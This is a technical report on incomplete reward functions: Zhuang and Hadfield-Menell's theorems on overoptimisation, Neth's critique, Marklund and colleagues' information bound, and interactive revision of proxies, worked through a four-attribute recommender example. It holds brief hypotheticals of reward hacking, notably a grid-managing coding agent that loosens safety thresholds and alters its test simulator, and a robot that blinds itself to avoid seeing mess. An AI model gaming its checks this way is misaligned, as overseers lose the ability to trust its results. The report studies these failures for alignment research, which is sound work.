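# Revising reward functions over time, or letting them refer to the full state, as remedies for incomplete objectives

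## What goes wrong when an objective leaves things out?

An incomplete objective is a goal for an AI system that covers only part of what the people behind it care about. In many AI systems, a designer writes or trains a function that scores outcomes, and an optimisation algorithm searches for behaviour that makes the score as high as possible. Anything the function omits has no effect on the score, so a thorough search can use it up without lowering the score. One remedy researchers have proposed is to revise the function during optimisation. Another is to let the function refer to everything that matters in the state of the world, even if only to keep most of it unchanged.

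In economics, a *principal* delegates a task to an *agent*, whose actions may not serve the principal's interests. This is the principal-agent problem, a name that *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) traces to economics, law and political science. In AI, the agent is the AI system, and the principal is the person or organisation whose interests it is meant to serve. The principal's *true utility* is their full ranking of the states the world might be in. The agent instead works from a *reward function*, a rule that assigns numbers to behaviour or its results. A reward function that stands in for true utility is a *proxy objective*.

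*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical utility company that puts a coding agent in charge of the software that runs an energy grid. The company rewards the agent for few outages and for code that passes periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when sensor readings cross a safety threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds, then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. Its score improves while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. The company cared about that risk but had hoped that rewarding few outages and passing tests would be enough to address it.

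For language models, the proxy is often itself learned. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, and developers use the comparisons to train a *reward model* that predicts human judgements. They then train the language model to score well on it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines a proxy as misspecified whenever it fails to rank outputs in the same order as the true objective. Doubling every score is therefore harmless, because the ranking stays the same. A misspecified proxy may lead to *reward hacking*, in which the model scores highly on the proxy through behaviour that the principal does not want.

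### Missing attributes, wrong weights and bad measurements

*Misspecification* is any error in a proxy. Most results on revised and full-state objectives concern only one kind, incompleteness. An *attribute* is any measurable aspect of the world that the principal cares about. A proxy is *incomplete* if it depends on only some of the attributes that true utility depends on, and the ones it omits are its *unmentioned attributes*. A proxy can also be misspecified because it includes every attribute but weighs them wrongly, or because it measures an attribute badly.

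*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) uses road traffic to illustrate three flaws in proxy objectives. In its example, a city wants short commutes and, to limit carbon emissions, little acceleration. A proxy that penalises acceleration too lightly gives it the wrong weight. A proxy that rewards high average speed instead of short commutes measures congestion badly. If the city monitors speed only on highways to save money, the agent can push congestion onto local streets.

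Pan and colleagues call the highway case an error of scope, but it is also a missing attribute if one lists traffic on local streets separately. They have no category for plain omission. In a simulated epidemic, they test a proxy that counts health and economic costs but ignores political cost, and they classify it as a bad measurement. This is less a mistake than a result of categories whose boundaries depend on how finely one lists the attributes. The everyday proxies in Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* also fit more than one category. Step count, for example, is a poor measure of health and also leaves out nearly everything else that health consists of.

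Omission is not always the worst error, since an objective can include every relevant attribute and still lead to a bad plan if it trades them off wrongly. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) describes a restaurant agent that buys ingredients and prepares meals on a budget. Its designers have trained it to value the number of meals and customer satisfaction, and it has accurate data on both. Yet for some ways of trading one against the other, the plan it rates highest is to serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely. This result shows what some wrong trade-offs can do, but it gives no reason to think that a typical one is this bad.

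Omission still deserves separate treatment because it is repaired differently. A principal can change a weight that looks wrong, but a forgotten attribute doesn't appear in the written objective, so the principal has no weight to check.

### Where the idea came from

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, described the problem in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), a short comment on Edge.org. When a system optimises a function of n variables but the objective depends on only k of them, with k smaller than n, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be very bad for them. Russell compared this outcome to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. He was replying to Jaron Lanier's *The Myth Of AI* (2014), which dismissed talk of machines taking over as a kind of religion. Russell's argument doesn't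 depend on machines taking over, only on a capable optimiser with an incomplete objective.

*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the AI safety site Alignment Forum, objects that Russell's claim that omitted variables go to extremes is not immediately obvious. They probably do if the objective drives its own variables to unusual values, but they may not if it requires only plausible values. The objection is fair, since Russell's remark doesn't describe a mechanism that ties the k variables to the rest.

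In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) describe a robot that must move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the room holds many other things the robot could break, such as walls and electrical sockets, and penalising each in advance may not be feasible. An objective that covers only one aspect of a large environment, they argue, implicitly expresses indifference to the others, so an agent may cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage at its task.

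"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" calls damage to things the objective leaves out *negative side effects*. It distinguishes them from reward hacking, a trick that satisfies the letter of the objective, as when a cleaning robot switches off its own vision so that it sees no mess. Later usage is looser, and "reward hacking" in its broad sense covers both. The paper also suggests that the designer's real wish may be closer to "do the task and otherwise disturb little", which is the starting point for the full-state remedy.

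The idea of revising the objective has a different source. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compared reward functions with contracts, which economists have long regarded as unavoidably incomplete. They concluded that misspecified rewards are routine and predictable, so designers should plan for them. They also compared designers who expect to iterate on a deployed reward function with parties who expect to renegotiate an incomplete contract they have signed.

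### The model

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), a paper for the 2020 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, expresses these observations mathematically. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) cites it as the formal statement of alignment as a principal-agent problem. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the principal "the human" and the agent "the robot"; this report uses both pairs of terms interchangeably.

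A state of the world is a list of L numbers, s = (s₁, …, s_L), one for each attribute. True utility U(s) is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, so a bad thing such as noise must be represented with its sign reversed, as quiet.

The principal cannot have everything at once, because a state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a continuous function that strictly increases in every attribute. One can read C as resources used minus resources available. While C(s) < 0, the agent can raise one attribute without lowering another, but once C(s) = 0, it must lower one to raise another. Each attribute also has a minimum value, bᵢ.

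The principal then chooses J of the L attributes, with J < L, and gives the agent a proxy utility function Ũ that depends only on those J. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the proxy leaves attributes out because limits of engineering and human thought make listing all of them intractable.

From the starting state s⁽⁰⁾ the agent changes the world continuously. If f(u) is the rate of change at time u, the state at time t is

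s⁽ᵗ⁾ = s⁽⁰⁾ + ∫₀ᵗ f(u) du,

and every state along the way must be feasible. The model makes one further demand, *complete optimisation*: in the long run the proxy utility approaches the highest value that any feasible state allows, or grows without limit if there is no highest value. Beyond this the agent is a black box. It may take any route, including a wasteful one that destroys an unmentioned attribute for almost no gain. (An *efficient agent*, which changes attributes no more than its gain on the proxy requires, is an extra assumption that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell bring in only for one of the remedies.) Because the model says so little about the route, what they prove about fixed proxies holds for any optimisation algorithm that meets the demand.

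The constraint provides the mechanism missing from Russell's remark. All the attributes draw on the same resources, so an agent can increase the proxy by taking resources from the unmentioned attributes, and an agent that optimises completely will eventually take them all. The exception in the Alignment Forum post still holds, because an agent that has modest targets or stops early does not optimise completely.

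The model optimistically assumes that the agent observes the J mentioned attributes without error and that the principal weighs them perfectly, so any harm comes from omission alone. But it also makes the strong assumption that the agent optimises completely. Developers often stop training early or penalise a language model for drifting from its original behaviour, and Marklund and colleagues count both practices as ways of limiting what the agent can do. They also say it remains unclear whether the catastrophic scenarios in earlier work, including the paper that presents this model, are easy to avoid.

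### A recommender with four attributes

The paper's own illustration is a system that ranks posts or videos for users. The designer cares about four attributes: advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). (The letter C does double duty, for diversity and for the constraint function; the function always appears with its argument, as C(s).) True utility is the plain sum, and the users' finite attention and the limited space on the screen set the constraint:

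U = A + B + C + D, with A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100.

Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and community well-being is extremely hard. The designers in the example settle for revenue (A) and engagement quality (B), which are J = 2 of the L = 4 attributes, so the natural proxy is Ũ = A + B.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the starting point in words, as a chronological or random ranking with high diversity and well-being. To work through a calculation, we add our own numbers to their example, setting all four floors to 0 and starting the system at (1, 1, 7, 7). We chose floors of 0 because C(s) must rise with every attribute in the model. It would not do so if attributes could be negative, since the square of a negative number grows as the number falls.

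| Attribute | In the proxy? | Starting value | Value in the best feasible state | Sensitivity at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, advertising revenue | yes | 1 | 5 | 1/2 |
| B, engagement quality | yes | 1 | 5 | 1/2 |
| C, content diversity | no | 7 | 5 | 1/14 |
| D, community well-being | no | 7 | 5 | 1/14 |
| True utility U | | 16 | 20 | |

The starting state uses the whole budget, because 1 + 1 + 49 + 49 = 100. The best state, (5, 5, 5, 5), also uses all of it. This state is best because, for a fixed sum of squares, the sum of the numbers is largest when they are equal. Its sum is 20 and the starting sum is 16, so the principal begins four units short of the best the constraint permits.

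*Sensitivity*, in the last column, is the gain in true utility from an attribute per unit of resource spent on it. It equals the marginal utility ∂U/∂sᵢ divided by the marginal resource cost ∂C/∂sᵢ, which is 1/(2sᵢ) in this example. At the start, a small amount of attention adds seven times as much utility when it goes to revenue or engagement quality as when it goes to diversity or well-being. The proxy A + B is therefore a sensible choice at the start, because the principal should want some attention moved away from diversity and well-being. But the proxy doesn't indicate when to stop, and moving too much attention leads to *overoptimisation*, the stage at which further gains on the proxy lower true utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under conditions their example meets, every fixed incomplete proxy leads to overoptimisation.

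In the same example, an omission is the extreme case of a wrong weight. If the proxy includes all four attributes but gives well-being half its proper weight, the agent finishes near (5.55, 5.55, 5.55, 2.77), where true utility is about 19.4, short of 20 but still well above the start. As the weight falls further, so does well-being. A weight of 0 is the same as leaving well-being out, and well-being then reaches its floor of 0. The restaurant agent did worse with an error that looked milder because its set of options had a different shape.

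### The two remedies

The first remedy is *interactive revision*, in which, at regular intervals, the principal looks at the state the agent has produced and keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the agent off. The second is *full-state reference*, in which the objective or its constraints may depend on every attribute, including those whose value to the principal nobody has specified.

The second remedy, described in the abstract of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* as allowing "reward functions that reference the full state", keeps the same incomplete proxy but requires the agent to hold each unmentioned attribute at its starting value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse this impact-minimising agent in section 4.1. In the recommender, the agent works on revenue and engagement quality while holding diversity and well-being at 7 each. It has to be able to tell when diversity or well-being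 changes, but it needs no information about what either is worth. The principal therefore doesn't have to write down everything they value, which would already solve the problem if they could do it.

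## When does optimising a fixed, incomplete objective leave the principal worse off?

In the recommender example, an agent that fully optimises revenue (A) plus engagement quality (B) ends at about (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0). It removes all attention from diversity (C) and well-being (D) and splits the budget equally between A and B. True utility ends at 14.14, below its starting value of 16.

The same proxy can also help. Suppose the platform had started at (3, 3, 3, 3), with a poor ranking that uses only 36 of the 100 units of attention. True utility would have risen from 12 to 14.14. The agent ends up at the same point wherever it starts, so a principal who starts with low utility has less to lose from an incomplete objective.

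Adding attributes to the proxy helps too. If the proxy is the plain sum of J attributes, the agent divides the budget equally among them and true utility ends at 10√J, which is 10 for one attribute, 14.14 for two, 17.32 for three and 20 for all four. Starting from (1, 1, 7, 7), optimising an incomplete proxy therefore leaves the principal worse off if it includes any two attributes, but better off if it includes any three.

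### Why unmentioned attributes fall to their floors

The first theorem in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell applies to any continuous proxy that depends on J < L attributes and strictly increases in each of them. If the state converges to some s* as the agent optimises the proxy, then every attribute k that the proxy leaves out is at its lower bound, s*ₖ = bₖ.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the agent settles at a state s* in which an unmentioned attribute k is still above its floor.

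1. Lower k by a small amount ε that keeps it above the floor. The proxy stays the same, because it doesn't depend on k.
2. The constraint function C(s) strictly increases in every attribute, so lowering k frees some resources.
3. C(s) is also continuous, so the agent can spend those resources on raising a mentioned attribute j by some small amount δ and still meet the constraint.
4. The proxy strictly increases in j, so the new state scores higher than s*.

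But an agent that optimises completely can only settle at a state with the highest feasible score, so it cannot settle at s*. In the recommender, an agent at (7, 7, 1, 1) can cut well-being from 1 to 0 and use the freed attention to raise revenue from 7 to 7.07. Economists know a similar pattern from employment, and *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) credits Holmström and Milgrom (1991) with the basic result that agents shift effort towards tasks that can be measured.

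The proof uses no facts about true utility. Neth points out that the theorem therefore covers a proxy that the principal doesn't value and chose only because it correlates with something valuable. If true utility is x and the proxy is y, the agent drives x to its minimum, however closely the two were correlated before. This is one explanation of why correlations often break down once somebody optimises one of the variables.

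For the same reason, the theorem can't show that the principal loses anything. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that the end state may be optimal, and Neth gives an example in which it is. Two attributes share a budget, x + y ≤ 5, and true utility is x + 2y. Since a unit of y uses as much of the budget as a unit of x and adds twice as much utility, the principal would want the whole budget to go to y, which is what an agent with the proxy y does.

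### When there is no limit to the harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives conditions under which complete optimisation is bound to end badly. It needs two definitions.

For a given proxy, a problem is *u-costly* if completely optimising the proxy is sure to bring true utility down to u or lower. In symbols, if lim sup Ũ(s⁽ᵗ⁾) equals the highest feasible proxy value, then lim inf U(s⁽ᵗ⁾) ≤ u. If the proxy converges to that value, then lim U(s⁽ᵗ⁾) ≤ u. The version with lim sup and lim inf covers an agent that repeatedly returns to near-maximal proxy scores without settling there, in which case true utility also repeatedly falls to near u or lower. Neth writes the convergent case with lim sup U instead of lim U, which is safer because true utility may not have a limit.

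The other definition is *compactness*. For a number u, take the set of states that are affordable and worth at least u to the principal:

{s ∈ ℝᴸ : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}.

Because U and C are continuous, a set of this kind is closed, so it is compact if it is also bounded. If it is bounded, changing the world far enough in any one direction must lead to a state that is infeasible or has utility below u. The definition leaves out the lower bounds bᵢ.

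By Theorem 2, the set above is compact for every u if and only if, for every u, every continuous and strictly increasing proxy based on J < L attributes, and every unmentioned attribute k, there is a number B such that optimisation is u-costly whenever bₖ < B. In other words, when these sets are compact, complete optimisation will lead to an outcome at least as bad as any given level if the floor under some unmentioned attribute is low enough.

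In another of Neth's examples, the attributes are happiness (x) and beauty (y), true utility is x + y, the constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and the proxy is happiness alone. With both floors at 0, the agent ends at about (4.25, 0), where true utility is 4.25. If the floor under beauty is lowered to −5, the agent gives up five units of beauty for 0.07 more happiness, and true utility falls to −0.68. With a floor of −100, true utility falls to about −95.7, while happiness rises only to 4.32. For u = 0, the number B in the theorem is about −4.32, because every feasible state with less beauty than that has true utility below 0.

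The proof that compactness leads to harm extends the argument for Theorem 1. For a given level u, the set of feasible states worth at least u is compact, so some state in it has the highest proxy score in the set. If the floor under attribute k is low enough, k is still above it in that state, and the agent can again raise the proxy score by trading a little of k for a little of some mentioned attribute. An agent that optimises completely must therefore eventually exceed the highest score in the set, and any feasible state that exceeds it is worth less than u.

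For the converse, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suppose that the set is unbounded for some u. Then there is a sequence of feasible states, each with true utility of at least u, along which some attribute goes to plus or minus infinity. They construct a proxy that keeps rising along this sequence and a route through its states, so the agent can optimise the proxy completely while true utility repeatedly returns to u or more. Neth's budget x + y ≤ 5 is an example. With the proxy y, lowering the floor under x from 0 to −5 raises final true utility from 10 to 15, because each unit taken from x allows one more unit of y, which adds twice as much utility as a unit of x.

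### Diminishing returns

Compactness is hard to judge directly, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer three conditions, in Proposition 1, that together guarantee it:

- The sensitivity of each attribute never increases as the attribute grows, and tends to 0.
- U and C are both additively separable, meaning that each is a sum of terms that depend on one attribute apiece.
- The marginal cost ∂C/∂sᵢ of every attribute is at least some fixed η > 0.

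Sensitivity can fall because people value extra units less or because extra units take more resources to produce. Either way, if an agent keeps moving resources from k to j, each unit of resource eventually does less good in j than it did in k, and the gap never closes after that. The minimum marginal cost ensures that each unit taken from k releases at least η of resource, so the losses grow without limit as the agent continues. Separability lets the proof compare attributes one at a time, but it excludes many ordinary cases in which attributes make each other more valuable. For example, diversity might be worth more on a platform where engagement is of high quality.

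These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Neth's constraint 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20 satisfies compactness even though the partial derivative of 2ˣ + 2ʸ with respect to beauty approaches 0 as beauty falls.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present the recommender as an example that meets the conditions of Theorem 2, but its constraint fits the model only with floors at or above 0, which limit the harm. Even with floors of −10, the agent would stop at 0, because going lower would use up attention again, and true utility would still end at 14.14. The example illustrates overoptimisation, but not utility falling without limit, which is the more alarming part of the theorem.

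### Neth's objections to compactness

Neth argues that compactness is in one way too weak to explain why proxies fail and in another way too strong.

Compactness is too weak a condition because it doesn't imply that the principal ends up worse off. In the example with happiness and beauty, compactness holds and the agent ends with a true utility of 4.25. A principal who starts at (3, 3), with a utility of 6, is worse off, but one who starts at (2, 2), with a utility of 4, gains slightly. This is because the floor under beauty stops the agent before it has done more harm than good. The same can happen with the recommender. If some outside rule kept diversity and well-being from falling below 2, the agent would finish at about (6.78, 6.78, 2, 2), where true utility is 17.56, up from 16 at the start. With floors of exactly 1, true utility would end where it started, at 16.

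Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell list a low enough floor as one of two key criteria in the theorem, though *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), an early supplement to their paper, lists only compactness. But in their introduction they omit the floor condition and claim that, from any initial state, optimising any fixed incomplete proxy eventually makes the principal arbitrarily worse off. That doesn't follow in a world whose floors are already given, and Neth's start at (2, 2) is a counterexample.

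Compactness is too strong because it excludes every true utility function that is bounded below. If utility never falls below some value, then for any u beneath that value, every feasible state has utility of at least u. The set of feasible states extends to minus infinity in every attribute, so it isn't compact. Neth replaces x + y with a sigmoid of x + y, an S-shaped function whose values all lie between 0 and 1. The principal ranks all states as before and the agent ends in the same corner, but compactness now fails. Compactness therefore depends on which numerical scale represents the ranking, so it can't be the reason that the agent's behaviour is bad. There is also a separate reason to allow bounded utility functions, which is that unbounded ones cause well-known problems for decisions under uncertainty.

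The theorem can be partly defended. Its conclusion is that utility can become arbitrarily low, which is impossible for a utility function with a lower limit, so the theorem had to exclude such functions. Neth's objection doesn't affect the mathematics, but it succeeds against compactness as a general account of when proxies do harm, which is how readers are likely to interpret compactness.

### Comparing the end state with the best state and with the start

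Neth's replacements for compactness build on Theorem 1. If unmentioned attributes end at their minimum values, the only remaining question is how bad that is for the principal.

*Minimal Balance* holds if every feasible state that maximises true utility has at least one unmentioned attribute above its floor. An agent that converges on the highest proxy score then misses the best state. Neth compares the attributes to parties bargaining over a fixed stock of resources, and the proxy to the deal some of them would strike if the others were absent. In this analogy, Minimal Balance requires a fair deal to give something to at least one absent party. The condition can fail even where compactness holds, for instance when the unmentioned attribute takes so many resources and adds so little to true utility that the best feasible state contains none of it.

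*Actual Balance* holds if some attribute k that the proxy doesn't mention starts above its floor, and every feasible state with k at its floor is worse than the starting state. Optimising the proxy then eventually leaves the principal worse off than doing nothing. Neth's example is a university department that maximises its publication count. The department might benefit from publishing many more papers that are each slightly less significant, but no number of papers would make up for losing all significance.

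Minimal Balance and Actual Balance depend on much less than compactness does. The first depends only on which states are best and the second only on how states rank, so replacing x + y with its sigmoid doesn't change whether either condition holds.

For the recommender, Minimal Balance holds because the best state is (5, 5, 5, 5). Actual Balance, as Neth defines it, fails for the start at (1, 1, 7, 7), because setting either well-being or diversity to 0 and the other three attributes to 5.77 gives a true utility of 17.32, which is better than the start's 16. Yet optimising the proxy A + B leaves the principal worse off, because it reduces both well-being and diversity to 0. Actual Balance is therefore stricter than necessary. It would be enough to require that every feasible state with *all* the unmentioned attributes at their floors is worse than the start. This weaker condition holds here,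 since no such state has a true utility above 14.14. Neth's informal gloss, that minimising everything outside the proxy will make things worse, fits the weaker condition better than it fits Actual Balance.

Each of these conditions may seem plausible but is hard to check, because a principal who has forgotten an attribute can't consider what the world would be like without it.

Neth also defines two measures of the loss from optimising a proxy. *Ideal proxy loss* is the true utility of the best feasible state minus that of the state the proxy leads to. *Actual proxy loss* is the true utility of the starting state minus that of the state the proxy leads to. In the recommender, ideal proxy loss is 20 − 14.14 = 5.86 from any starting state. Actual proxy loss is 1.86 from (1, 1, 7, 7) and −2.14 from (3, 3, 3, 3), where a negative loss means the principal gains.

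On Neth's comparison, finding and maximising true utility is better than optimising the proxy if it uses up less utility than the ideal proxy loss, which is 5.86 here. But the principal can also decline to optimise anything and keep the present utility of 16. If finding and maximising true utility used up 5, the principal would end up with 15, which is more than the proxy's 14.14 but less than the 16 from leaving the platform alone. A principal with a status quo this good should therefore give up at most 4, the difference between the best state's utility of 20 and the present 16.

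### How soon the harm arrives

These results all concern the limit of the optimisation, and none gives a rate. Neth stresses that we can't say anything about rates without further assumptions about the agent's route. The recommender shows how much this matters. Suppose the agent keeps A equal to B and C equal to D, and spends the whole budget throughout.

| A and B, each | C and D, each | Proxy A + B | True utility |
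|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.40 | 6 | 18.81 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.48 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

On this route, the principal is at least as well off as at the start until the proxy reaches 14, when the agent has made almost 99 per cent of the possible gain in the proxy. True utility falls by 1.86 as the proxy rises by the last 0.14. An agent that stopped halfway would have left the principal much better off than at the start.

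Another route is just as consistent with the model. The agent could first let diversity and well-being collapse to 0 for no gain, which takes true utility from 16 to 2, and only then build up revenue and engagement quality. True utility would recover from 2 to 14.14 as the proxy rose, so anyone who began watching after the collapse would see both improving together. Theorem 1 predicts the same end state for both agents, so a principal can't use it to tell which one is at work. This complicates any plan to stop once things get worse, an approach Neth also considers.

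### A result that doesn't rely on shared resources

Marklund and colleagues give a similar warning about fixed objectives but argue for it differently. In their model, a designer has a true reward function r*, and the agent receives a proxy r̂. Both are *consequentialist*, meaning that they score outcomes and ignore the actions that led to them. The agent knows its environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The model has no attributes or budget. Marklund and colleagues use it to study how much information a proxy must contain about r* for the result to be safe.

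Marklund and colleagues define a safety threshold using two baselines. The *contemporary value*, V₀, is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's wishes. An untrained humanoid robot, for instance, would probably just fall over, which is useless but harmless. The *primordial value*, V̄, is the expected true reward when a highly capable agent maximises the best reward function that carries no information about what the designer wants. They expect V̄ to be close to 0 and far below V₀, because a capable agent would rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary target. They count an expected value below the safety threshold, V†, as catastrophic, and set V† between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀, where σ̄ is the standard deviation of true reward in the primordial case.

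Their theorem then gives a minimum for the information that a safe proxy contains:

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1 / sup pₐₜₜ) · d_KL(Bern(V†) ‖ Bern(V̄ + σ̄/2)).

The left side is the mutual information, in bits, between the true reward and the proxy. If the agent constructs the proxy from a fixed-length message, such as a file of human comparisons, the message must be at least this long. On the right, pₐₜₜ is the probability, averaged over environments, that a capable agent aiming at a particular outcome can bring it about. The formula uses the value for the most attainable outcome. The d_KL term, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, grows roughly with the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome. Because that outcome may be unattainable, the designer in effect needs a list of fallbacks, with an expected length of about 1/pₐₜₜ.

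For a coding agent that runs an energy grid, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of entries. These magnitudes don't come from the theorem, and they matter a great deal. With a threshold of 0.5, a value of 0.001 for V̄ + σ̄/2, and outcomes that are each attainable one time in a billion, the d_KL term is about 4 bits and the minimum is about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which is hardly prohibitive. The d_KL term grows only with the logarithm of 1/(V̄ + σ̄/2), so the requirement is impossible to meet only if good outcomes are almost unimaginably rare among all possible outcomes, or if attainability is far lower still.

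The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent and identically distributed, so an agent that learned one blackout is bad would learn nothing about the next one. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version in which outcomes fall into known groups, with the same reward for every outcome in a group and independent rewards across groups. The result then depends on how attainable each group is. They argue that the requirement stays just as large if the environment is deterministic and the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. That assumption is severe, because a broad group such as "the grid stays up all year" should be much easier to hit than any one exact history of the grid, and as its attainability approaches 1, the list of fallbacks shrinks to a single entry. Both versions also assume that what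 the designer values is independent of what is attainable, which is doubtful for people whose preferences formed in the world they live in.

Marklund and colleagues then prove that a poor proxy can be useful if the agent is limited, a result they call *Goldilocks' Law*. Their limited agent trades off expected proxy reward against a penalty for departing from the best uninformed policies. However few bits the designer can convey, there is some proxy and some positive level of optimisation pressure at which the agent does better than V₀, provided that those uninformed policies sometimes differ in true value. The proof uses a faint copy of the true reward with random noise added. This noise doesn't systematically favour any outcome, whereas a proxy that omits well-being errs in the same direction every time. The law therefore doesn't guarantee that a particular designer's proxy will help.

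The result of Marklund and colleagues covers far more kinds of objective, including learned reward models, than Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems, but it relies on assumptions about randomness that are less plausible than a shared budget. It holds on average over possible environments and preferences, so a particular badly informed proxy could still turn out well. It also applies only to a reward function that the designer fixes before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues expect that an agent whose objective is updated as it works could do better, but they leave open when such updates would avert catastrophe.

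## When does revising the objective along the way recover the loss?

In the recommender example, revision recovers most of the loss. Suppose the principal can name only two of the four attributes at a time but can change them often. If the agent wastes nothing and moves slowly between revisions, the principal is guaranteed a final true utility of at least 19.37, out of a feasible maximum of 20. Without revision, an agent that optimizes revenue plus engagement quality ends at 14.14. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove the general result behind these figures. The result also requires the principal to know which attributes are most sensitive at each revision, and learning this takes effort.

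### The interactive game

The game adds regular checks to the model with a fixed proxy. Let δ be the time between checks. At check number T:

1. The principal sees every state from the start up to time Tδ, then sends either a proxy or an OFF signal. The proxy may be the old one or a new one with different attributes, but it always leaves some attributes out.
2. On an OFF signal, the agent stops changing the world. On a new proxy, it chooses a new route that raises that proxy, where possible, towards its highest feasible value. If the principal keeps the old proxy, the agent keeps its old route.
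3. The agent follows its route for δ units of time, until the next check.

If the principal never changes the first proxy, the setting is the same as the original model, except that the principal can now switch the agent off. Overoptimisation is therefore no longer inevitable, and what matters is how much good the agent can do before the principal switches it off.

By Proposition 3, no interval between checks is short enough to guarantee a gain if the principal has to plan for the worst agent the model allows. The best guarantee is a gain of zero, which the principal gets by switching the agent off at once. In the proof, the agent raises a mentioned attribute at a tiny rate ε and lowers an unmentioned one at the rate 1/ε, so the proxy still goes up, as the model requires. However short the interval, some ε is small enough for the loss to exceed the gain before the next check. In the recommender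 example, such an agent could reduce diversity and well-being to 0 before the first check.

The proof doesn't account for the attributes' lower bounds, and with them, the proposition doesn't hold from every starting state. From (3, 3, 3, 3), leaving A + B in place is guaranteed to raise true utility eventually, however wasteful the route, but switching off immediately gives the best guarantee from (1, 1, 7, 7).

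### An agent that wastes nothing

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assume that the agent is efficient. A feasible state s is *efficiently reachable* from s⁽⁰⁾ if no other feasible state s′ scores at least as well on the proxy while changing no attribute more than s does, and at least one attribute less. In symbols, no feasible s′ has Ũ(s′) ≥ Ũ(s) and |s′ᵢ − sᵢ⁽⁰⁾| ≤ |sᵢ − sᵢ⁽⁰⁾| for every i, with the second inequality strict for at least one i. After each new proxy, an efficient agent visits only states that are efficiently reachable from its current state. It may still reduce well-being, but only to gain more revenue or engagement quality.

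This is a strong assumption. The definition covers changes in every attribute, including those the proxy leaves out, so the agent has to take some care with attributes its objective doesn't value. Revising the reward function over time therefore already uses part of the second remedy, which is to let the reward function refer to the full state.

The definition also doesn't determine which unmentioned attributes the agent reduces to raise the proxy, or which mentioned attributes it increases. From (1, 1, 7, 7), an efficient agent with the proxy A + B could reduce diversity and well-being equally, or reduce only well-being.

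Theorem 3 specifies a proxy for the principal to send to such an agent. The principal picks the J attributes with the highest sensitivities in the current state, all strictly higher than those of the attributes left out. The proxy is true utility with the unmentioned attributes frozen at their current values, Ũ(s_J) = U(s_J, s_K⁽⁰⁾), where s_J stands for the mentioned attributes and s_K for the rest. In the recommender this gives A + B + 14, which ranks states the same way as A + B. The theorem guarantees that, in some neighbourhood of the current state, every efficiently reachable state with a higher proxy score also has higher true utility.

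The proof assumes that U is concave, C(s) is convex and both are smooth. It runs roughly as follows.

1. Sensitivities change continuously, so close to the current state there is a level α and a margin m such that every mentioned attribute has a sensitivity above α + m and every unmentioned one has a sensitivity below α − m.
2. An efficient agent never raises an unmentioned attribute, and it never leaves freed resources idle. If it spends R units of resource on the mentioned attributes, it has taken at most about R units from the others.
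3. True utility therefore gains at least (α + m)R and loses at most (α − m)R, a net gain of at least 2mR.
4. These are straight-line approximations, and their errors grow with the square of the distance moved. The gain grows in proportion to the distance, so it outweighs the errors if the move is short enough.

If the last attribute that would fit in the proxy ties in sensitivity with the first one left out, the principal can name fewer attributes. The guarantee fails only when the J + 1 most sensitive attributes all tie, where J is the maximum number of attributes the proxy can hold.

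### The recommender under revision

At (1, 1, 7, 7) the sensitivities are 0.5 each for revenue and engagement quality and 0.071 each for diversity and well-being, so the principal sends A + B. We assume for now that checks are so frequent that the agent hardly moves between them.

If the agent draws equally on diversity and well-being, the sensitivities of all four attributes converge at (5, 5, 5, 5). The guarantee holds up to the optimum of 20, where the principal switches the agent off.

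The run goes differently if the agent draws only on well-being. The table continues past the point where the principal should step in, assuming that A + B remains the objective and that the agent starts drawing on diversity once well-being is exhausted.

| A and B, each | C | D | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| 3 | 7 | 5.74 | 18.74 |
| 4.12 | 7 | 4.12 | 19.37 |
| 5 | 7 | 1 | 18 |
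| 5.05 | 7 | 0 | 17.10 |
| 5.77 | 5.77 | 0 | 17.32 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 |

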